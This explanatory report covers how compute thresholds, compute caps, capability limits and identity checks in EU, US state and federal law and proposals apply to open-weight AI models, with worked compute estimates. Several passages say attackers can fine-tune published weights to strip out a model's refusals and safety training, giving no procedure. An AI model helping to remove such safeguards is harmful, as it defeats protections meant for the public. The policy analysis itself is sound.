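# Compute caps, identity checks and open-weight AI models

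## What are open-weight models, compute caps and identity checks?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on. A compute cap is a rule that forbids training a model with more than a set amount of computation, either entirely or without permission. An identity check is a requirement to establish who a user or customer is, or some fact about them such as age or nationality, before giving them access.

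Compute caps and identity checks are among the laws and proposals that limit AI by the computation behind a model, by what the model can do, or by who may use it. Slater (2026) observes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that such proposals too often assume a single company builds the product, decides how to distribute it and can control how people use it. That assumption fits ChatGPT or Claude well enough, but not an open-weight model, whose files are stored on other people's computers.

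### Weights and hosts

A trained language model consists of an architecture, which sets the order of the calculation, and weights, which are numbers that largely determine the output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly as the model processes text, until its predictions improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights matter for policy because they hold what the model has learned, so publishing them lets others reuse and adapt it. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese developer, reports that its model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

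A hosted model is one that users can reach only through a provider's servers, using a website, an app or a programming interface (API). A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private. Because every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, the provider can ask users to identify themselves, log requests and search the logs for abuse, limit how many requests each customer sends, filter inputs and outputs, replace the model with a corrected version, or shut it down.

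The large American providers already use identity checks. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require an original government-issued ID, and a selfie if requested, before it gives access to certain models or features, and each person may verify only one account or organization. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure, run by a contractor, Persona, and adds that Anthropic may ban accounts that repeatedly break its rules. The age check described in Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* establishes much less about a user. Another contractor, Yoti, examines the evidence and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed or failed, so Anthropic doesn't see the user's ID.

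A developer that publishes weights gives up these controls over everyone who downloads them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats publication as the critical boundary because the developer can no longer update safety filters, monitor usage, revoke access or shut the system down afterwards. When OpenAI published two open-weight models, it warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune them (train them further on data of the attackers' choosing) to get past the models' refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor withdraw access.

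Open-weight models are also harder to correct. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that a host can roll out a fix to all its users, while the developer of an open-weight model can offer a new version but cannot make anyone install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released.

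Hosting a model gives a developer only partial control over it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that even a host can see little of what its customers do with the output. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Doing the same to a model with public weights is far cheaper, and nobody can undo it.

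Many companies host open-weight models, running them on their own servers and selling access. These companies can check identities and keep logs just as OpenAI can. But nobody controls all use of a model once its weights are published, so a customer who dislikes one host's checks can go to another host or download the weights and run the model themselves.

### Open-weight and open-source

Most downloadable models are not open source in the full sense of the term, though news reports and developers often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study and modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters (the weights and other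 learned or configured values), the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers who cannot share the data itself may keep it private but must still describe it.

Most leading downloadable models come without their training code and data, so Tse and colleagues prefer to call them "open-weight". BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, was released with its weights, data and code, but its licence restricts some uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it one step short of fully open and notes that people still disagree about which restrictions, if any, a model can have and still be called "open source".

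The distinction between open-weight and open-source models matters a good deal for research, since outsiders cannot repeat a training run from the weights alone. It matters much less for control, because the host loses its powers once the weights are public, whether or not the data and code are also released. It can matter in court, however, when a statute exempts "open source" and a developer has published only weights.

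### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is then like the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at that rate.

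For language models there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one, and the active parameters are those used to process a single token. The six is the approximate number of operations for each active parameter and each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The rule is a good approximation that leaves out some smaller items.

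Estimating training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens agrees with the figures regulators use. The European Commission (2025) attached an annex on training compute to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, whose training compute is given as 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Six times 3.8 billion times 3.3 trillion gives the same number.

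DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and is by now a historical case, but DeepSeek documented it unusually well. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that its network contains many sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. Of the 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Hence:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

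Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too high. That error would move the model from below a legal threshold of 10²⁵ to above it.

DeepSeek's reported chip time provides a rough check on this total. Pre-training, the main training stage, took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Dividing the total by those hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, a believable working rate for hardware one generation newer than the A100.

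There is disagreement about what to include in the count. After pre-training, DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers. Together, these stages made up between 4 and 5 percent of the total, which excludes earlier research and test runs. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because later stages use little compute and other developers repeat them many times on the same model. The EU's AI Act counts every activity before release that is meant to improve the model, including generating artificial training data. The choice hardly changes the result for DeepSeek-V3's own training run. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Counting operations misses most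 of that gain, however broadly the law defines the count.

### Thresholds, caps and capability limits

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. For example, a hypothetical law could require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to notify a regulator and submit test results within thirty days. The developer could still train and release the model if it met these requirements.

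A compute cap stops the training itself. A hypothetical law could ban training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without a regulator's permit, or ban it entirely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes tiered proposals that require permits for high-compute models. Some also set a level that no developer may exceed except in special cases, such as a multinational safety project.

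A capability limit bans a model or places conditions on it because of what it can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Suppose a law barred the release of any model that, in a prescribed test, could break into the control system of a simulated power station without human help. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below both of the invented compute lines, but this law would still bar its release if it could break into the system in the test.

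Compute has practical advantages for legislators. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate it before training starts and that outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can verify it. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, after which capability tests help decide what the developer must do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is more cautious, because capability is already an imperfect guide to risk and compute is a less direct one. On this view, a high-stakes decision should not rest on compute alone. A hard cap does, so compute has to be a better guide to risk for a cap than for a reporting threshold. Capability limits have a different weakness, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Open-weight models have to be tested between training and publication, because a bad result after publication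 comes too late to keep the weights private.

A compute threshold can also act almost as a ban on publishing the weights of models above it. Suppose a law required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to shut down every running copy on request. A developer that only hosts its model could comply, but one that had published the weights could not. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) states that such a developer has no means of shutting down the systems that others build with its weights. To comply, developers would have to keep their models above the threshold closed, even though the law never mentioned open weights.

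### Where a rule can act

Rules can apply at five points between the factory and the user. The last column shows what happens at each point when someone runs a published model on their own machines.

| Place | Who has to comply | What a rule might demand | On one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of chips | Manufacturer, exporter or dealer | A licence, or a check on the buyer | Exists only when the owner buys hardware |
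| Rented computing power | Cloud provider | Customer identification, reports of large training runs | Absent |
| Training | Developer | Notification, testing, staying under a cap | Already past, unless the owner trains the model further |
| Publication of weights | Developer, and sites that distribute the files | Tests or permission beforehand, or no release | Already past, unless the owner republishes |
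| Use through a host | Host | Identity checks, logs, filters, refusal of service | Absent |

So a person with a downloaded model and a suitable computer meets none of the five at the moment of use. This is what attracts many users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the benefits that users can keep sensitive data on their own devices instead of sending it to another company's servers. It also means that nobody is in a position to refuse a request.

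The number of people in that situation depends on the size of the model. A small one runs on a laptop. The largest need expensive equipment and people who know how to operate it, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Others will have to rent the equipment, which involves a cloud provider again, although a provider that rents out bare machines may know who is paying without knowing which model is running.

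Rules meant to affect the self-sufficient user must therefore act earlier, on the hardware, the training or the release. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open weights should take precautions at lower capability levels than hosts do, because no later control can make up for a mistake. This is a reason for caution before release, but it does not settle how much caution a law should require, or whether the law can bind a developer in another country.

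Three questions apply to any compute cap, capability limit or identity check. Does it cover the open-weight model at all, or do the model's compute, its abilities or its developer's location put it outside the rule? Does the rule still have any effect once copies are on machines that no provider monitors? And if a government claimed that its rule had slowed open-weight models down, or a critic claimed that it had crippled them, what would the published measurements of those models have to look like for either to be right?

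## How do compute and capability limits in law treat published weights?

Whether a law covers an open-weight model depends largely on what triggers the law, usually an amount of training compute, and on how it defines "deploy" or "place on the market". In most of the texts below, that definition includes publishing weights. Most of these texts set thresholds, and none of the laws in force discussed here caps training compute.

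### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of these laws. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes such risk once training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

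Publishing weights counts as placing a model on the market. The Act's recitals list direct download as one way to do this, along with programming interfaces and physical copies. The Act still covers a model offered free of charge if the developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

The Act exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on their models, unless the models are classed as posing systemic risk. The developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that forbids commercial use disqualifies the model. The developer can keep the training data and code private, so a model that doesn't meet the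 Open Source Initiative's definition may still qualify.

This relief does not cover models with systemic risk. An open-weight developer of such a model has the same duties as OpenAI or Google. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The testing duty works well enough for open weights, since the developer can test before publication. Reducing risk is harder because any safeguard has to be in the weights, and if that is not enough, the developer has to withhold them. The developer depends on other people to tell it about incidents. Protecting the weights against theft makes little sense once anyone can download them.

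The Commission's power to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, enforceable since August 2026, is least suited to open weights. The Act defines a recall, for AI systems, as a measure *aiming* to get the system returned, taken out of service or disabled, so an attempt that fails could still count. Once weights have been downloaded, a provider could delete its own repository, ask other sites to delete their copies, and warn known users. Those steps would slow further distribution, but existing copies would keep working, and a user who "returned" a file would still have it.

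Someone who modifies a downloaded model may also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines set the cutoff for the compute used in the modification at one-third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times the systemic-risk threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule therefore exempts from a provider's duties both small firms that adapt a model to their own work and people who make a model more dangerous with a little fine-tuning.

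### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any the developer uses for fine-tuning. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Customers can't copy a hosted model, so the definition seems meant to cover downloads as well as hosted services.

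SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. An open-weight developer can meet all of these requirements. It can write the documents before release and report incidents when it learns of them, and the security measures in its framework concern unreleased weights. SB 53 does not require developers to shut down or recall a published model.

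An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, did include a shutdown duty. Before training a model that would take more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Applying this duty to every copy would have made publishing weights practically illegal, so an amendment limited it to models and derivatives that the developer controls. As a result, the duty would not have covered published copies on other people's machines. The bill still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have mattered more to open-weight developers than the shutdown clause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

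New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The Illinois legislature passed a frontier-model bill, SB 315, in 2026, shortly before the federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's office counts Illinois, California and New York among the states whose frontier laws would become a federal matter under that draft.

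In Utah, a state bill of this type failed even though its sponsor belonged to the president's party. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 used the same 10²⁶ threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader opposing it, and it died in the Senate.

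### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* is the most detailed federal proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026. Its definitions resemble California's. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning, and "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

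The bill also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a "substantial modification", which is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. A company that first offers a model through a hosted service and later publishes the weights would therefore have to produce a second transparency report if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for deciding when a new assessment is needed.

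Duties increase with the developer's size:

- Any *frontier developer* would publish a transparency report before or at deployment, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.
- A *large* frontier developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending during the previous 36 months, would also write and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
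- A *very large* one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending in the same period, would come under continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization, with a report at least every six months.

A laboratory must meet both the revenue and the spending test to leave the lowest tier, and the figures include its affiliates. A laboratory with hardly any revenue can therefore stay in that tier however much it spends, unless its affiliates earn enough to meet the revenue test.

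An open-weight developer could meet most of these duties. The framework has to cover security only for "nonpublic model weights", so publishing the weights ends that obligation. The definition of a reportable incident isn't limited to nonpublic weights. It includes unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights, and it is unclear what counts as unauthorized when anyone may download them. A user who strips out the safety training has arguably done nothing unauthorized if the licence allows modification, but if the licence forbids it, the developer could have to report the same act once it learns of it. Developers would then have a reason to choose a licence that allows modification.

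The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons but excludes information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source *other than a foundation model*. This creates a less obvious difficulty for open-weight developers, who often argue that their release adds little because comparable models can already be downloaded. Under this wording, the availability of information from those models would not exclude it from the definition, although its availability in a textbook or journal article would.

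The verification scheme for the largest developers assumes that they keep some control over a model after release. If an assessor found that users had brought out a dangerous ability in a model six months after publication, it would recommend corrective action, and the developer would have to describe its response within seven days. But a developer that had published the weights could correct only its next version.

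#### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, that would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Violating an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

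An order would cover a very wide range of models. Unless it provided otherwise, it would apply to versions that people make by fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), pruning or merging with another model. It would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, as in distillation. It would bind a much narrower range of people: the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them.

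Suppose a company publishes weights on Monday and the Secretary issues an order on Friday. The company must take down its own files and stop running the model, including any fine-tuned versions it made. A partner that knows of the order and helps the company distribute the model must stop helping. A university that downloaded the weights on Tuesday and has no dealings with the company seems free to keep using them. The clause on modified models does not change this, because it defines which models an order covers, not whom the order binds.

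An order would therefore be most effective before publication, but the bill gives the government little warning because a developer may publish its transparency report at the same time as the model. Large developers would also send the government summaries of the risks from internal use, generally every three months, which might reveal a problem earlier. With open weights, an order that comes even a few days late could have no practical effect.

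#### Later changes to the bill

The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), describes a power to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but the bill contains no power to lower them. If more efficient training produced dangerous models below the thresholds, Congress would have to legislate to cover them.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. States could still regulate companies that only deploy models and keep rules protecting minors, including age verification. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws remain in force. The full text of the new version was still unpublished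 ten days later.

Politico reported that the rewritten bill adds broader incident reporting and new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The bill had not become law at the start of December, and it will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version relative to the one she wrote with Obernolte. As these reports describe them, neither the outline nor the changes Politico reported would alter how the bill treats published weights.

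### Bills that could stop a release

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill addresses open releases more explicitly than any other text here. It covers "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of deployment includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system".

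The bill would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without doing both, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that met both conditions could still publish its weights after an alarming test result. The programme would use its findings to propose permanent rules to Congress, and these might include licensing.

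An open-weight developer can meet all of these duties before release. It is less clear how the daily fine would work after an unlawful release. If the violation is the act of publishing, it ends that day. If it continues as long as the weights are available, the developer cannot end it by withdrawing the files, because other people have copies. Joining the programme late might stop the fine, since the prohibition depends on whether the developer is taking part.

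The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit AI systems based on their capabilities. According to the sponsors' summary, nobody could develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The bill would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Penalties would include prison terms of up to 20 years and, for companies, what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

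The phrase "can easily be modified" matters most for open weights, since anyone can try to modify them. A regulator would have to estimate what skilled outsiders could get such a model to do. The summary doesn't define "easily", which could mean an afternoon's work or several million dollars of computing. It also gives no compute figure for the ban, so even a small model could be banned if it were capable enough. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would require knowing where the copies are.

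Senate negotiators are working on a less drastic measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would cover the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. The negotiators had published no text as of September, so it is unknown whether "release" would include publishing weights or whether foreign developers would need clearance. In principle, blocking a release suits open weights better than ordering a recall, because the developer still has the only copy.

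### The White House review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary, capability-triggered review of advanced models before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials are to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licence for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. It adds that a company that stays out may still face national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

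On 4 August officials told AI companies that the review would not cover open-weight models. News reports differed in how they described the exemption. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* focused on Chinese models, while Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported an exemption for models made by American companies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), whose title also refers to American models, reported that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities had to go to the government for testing.

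These accounts are compatible, and together they put both American and Chinese open-weight models outside the review. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* supports this by citing an Axios report that the process applies only to closed models. All the evidence is second-hand, from people who described a private meeting or from reports about it, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The exemption may also be temporary, since Xinhua reports that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities advance sharply.

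The Standard sees competition with China as the likely motive. The Straits Times reports that the administration's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke in favour of American open-source AI, while other officials had considered restrictions on open-weight models. The newspaper describes the decision as a setback for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

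For control purposes, the scheme exempts the wrong models, because a late test is least useful for open-weight ones. But a voluntary scheme that included open weights would have had little influence on developers in China, and might have delayed only American developers.

### A true compute cap

No statute caps training itself, but a proposed international agreement would. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superintelligent AI, published the draft in November 2025. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and allow but monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, and would check compliance with these limits by tracking AI chips.

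This cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. About 100 Nvidia A100 chips running at peak speed would reach it in a year. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than three times the cap but below every legal threshold described here.

For new models, a training cap makes a separate rule on publishing large models nearly redundant, since nobody may train one. But the cap doesn't affect weights already in circulation. Running them involves no training, and adapting them can take far less compute than the post-training cap allows. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming the same working rate as estimated for its main training run. That is about a sixteenth of the cap and also below the monitoring level. Anyone with a downloaded model of that size could legally repeat this post-training under the draft, which is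 a research proposal that no government has adopted.

### The texts compared

| Text | Trigger | Does publishing weights count? | What presupposes control after release | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, as placing on the market | Recall; some mitigation of risks | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Yes | Nothing substantial | In force |
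| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Yes | Nothing substantial | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations; more duties by revenue and spending | Yes, and also a possible substantial modification | Corrective action by the largest developers; emergency orders | Proposed; under revision |
| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ operations | Yes, expressly | Possibly ending a daily fine | Introduced September 2025; not law |
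| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability, including what easy modification could add | The summary bans deployment without defining it | Destroying existing systems | Introduced September 2026; not law |
| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | Unknown | Unknown | No text published as of September |
| White House review | Classified cyber benchmark | Open-weight models reportedly exempt | Nothing | Voluntary; framework unpublished |
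| MIRI draft agreement | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training | The cap applies earlier, at training | Nothing for copies already in use | Research proposal |

Illinois's SB 315 belongs with the other state frontier laws.

### A foreign model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a laboratory outside the United States and the EU earns $10 million a year, has no rich parent company, and publishes a model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An American company downloads the weights and sells access to the model.

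Such a laboratory could plausibly exist. At DeepSeek's working rate, the run would take about 163 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour cost $2, the run would cost about $330 million, a third of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold for a "large" developer. Earlier experiments and other models might bring the total above $1 billion, but the laboratory would still not count as large, because its revenue of $30 million in three years would be below the $50 million required.

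The EU's AI Act applies if the laboratory makes its model available in Europe as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The model's training compute is twenty times the systemic-risk threshold, so the open-source exemptions don't apply, and the laboratory's small revenue does not exempt it either. The laboratory has to notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU and meet all the systemic-risk duties. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum exceeds the laboratory's annual revenue. A fine could be hard to collect if the laboratory has no assets in Europe.

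As SB 53 is worded, the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one. It owes California a transparency report and incident reports but does not need a safety framework, assuming the state can enforce its law against a foreign company that only put files online. New York's revenue threshold would also keep the laboratory out of the tier with heavier obligations.

The FRONTIER Act would give the same result at federal level. It covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which may well include a foreign laboratory that offers weights to Americans. The laboratory would owe only the duties of the lowest tier, though the Secretary could also issue an emergency order against it. S. 2938 would require the laboratory to join the testing programme before releasing the model in American commerce. The superintelligence ban would apply only if the model had the forbidden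 capabilities or could easily acquire them, and the White House review would not apply at all. If the laboratory's country had joined MIRI's proposed agreement, the training run itself would have been illegal because it used 200 times the compute allowed under the cap.

The American host has far fewer duties under these texts. It trained nothing, so it is not a frontier developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. In the EU, it would become the provider of a modified model only if it spent more than about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the modification, though it might owe duties under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems. S. 2938 would cover it if it substantially modified the model, and perhaps if holding a copy made it an owner. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind it only if it knew of the order and was acting with the laboratory, and a company that had simply downloaded public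 files could deny acting with the laboratory. The superintelligence ban would still apply to the host if it deployed a forbidden system, because the ban covers any person or entity that does so.

Fine-tuning could change the host's position under the FRONTIER Act. The bill adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so even a lightly tuned copy would remain a frontier model. But a frontier *developer* is an entity that trained such a model using the required amount of compute. A small American host could therefore become a frontier developer after a day of fine-tuning if the original run counts toward that amount, but would stay far below the threshold if only its own compute counts. The European one-third rule is generous, but it does set a numerical threshold for fine-tuning.

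These laws and bills thus place most of their duties on the laboratory that trained the model. In this example, no American or European court can easily reach that laboratory. The host is within reach, but to control the model's use through it, Congress or a state would need rules for hosts.

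## How long would a compute cap hold back open-weight models?

A compute cap doesn't limit how capable a model becomes, because developers keep getting more out of each operation through better network designs, training procedures and data. A model trained within the cap can therefore eventually match an older model that needed far more compute than the cap allows.

Effective compute puts a number on this. It is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency gained since a starting date, here the date when the cap was set:

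effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency gain since the cap was set

If methods have become six times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP gives a result that would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Faster chips don't raise the number of operations the cap allows, but they make a run cheaper, so more developers can afford to train right up to the cap.

### A cap set ten times below the frontier

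Suppose a government sets a cap at a tenth of the compute behind today's best model, and efficiency grows by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years, a run at the cap has an effective compute of cap × *g*ᵗ. It matches today's best model when *g*ᵗ = 10, which gives:

*t* = log 10 / log *g*

If efficiency triples every year, the gains offset the cap after 2.1 years. This falls to 1.3 years if efficiency grows 6× a year, 0.8 years at 16×, and 0.6 years (about seven months) at 60×.

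The same calculation works for other gaps, with the size of the gap in place of the 10. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement. At the same four rates, that gap would close 5.7, 3.5, 2.2 and 1.5 years after Grok 4's release.

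The formula gives the time needed to reach a fixed level of capability, but developers outside the cap would keep advancing. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if everyone's efficiency improved equally, a tenfold compute gap would become fiftyfold after one year and 250-fold after two. An open-weight developer under the cap would reach the old frontier in the time the formula gives, but would still fall further behind its unrestricted rivals.

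### Where the rates come from

In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) showed that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The 3× figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard samples of text. They started from a known relationship between a model's prediction error, its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

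error = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They then multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date, and fitted those growth rates to the data. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7× reduction a year, which later writers round up to 3×. The estimate covers only pre-training.

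The 6× figure, from December 2025, is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and modelled each score as:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, the researchers used model families in which the models share the same methods and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on *k*. The rate is 4× a year using the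 value for Llama 2 alone and 20× using the value for Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×.

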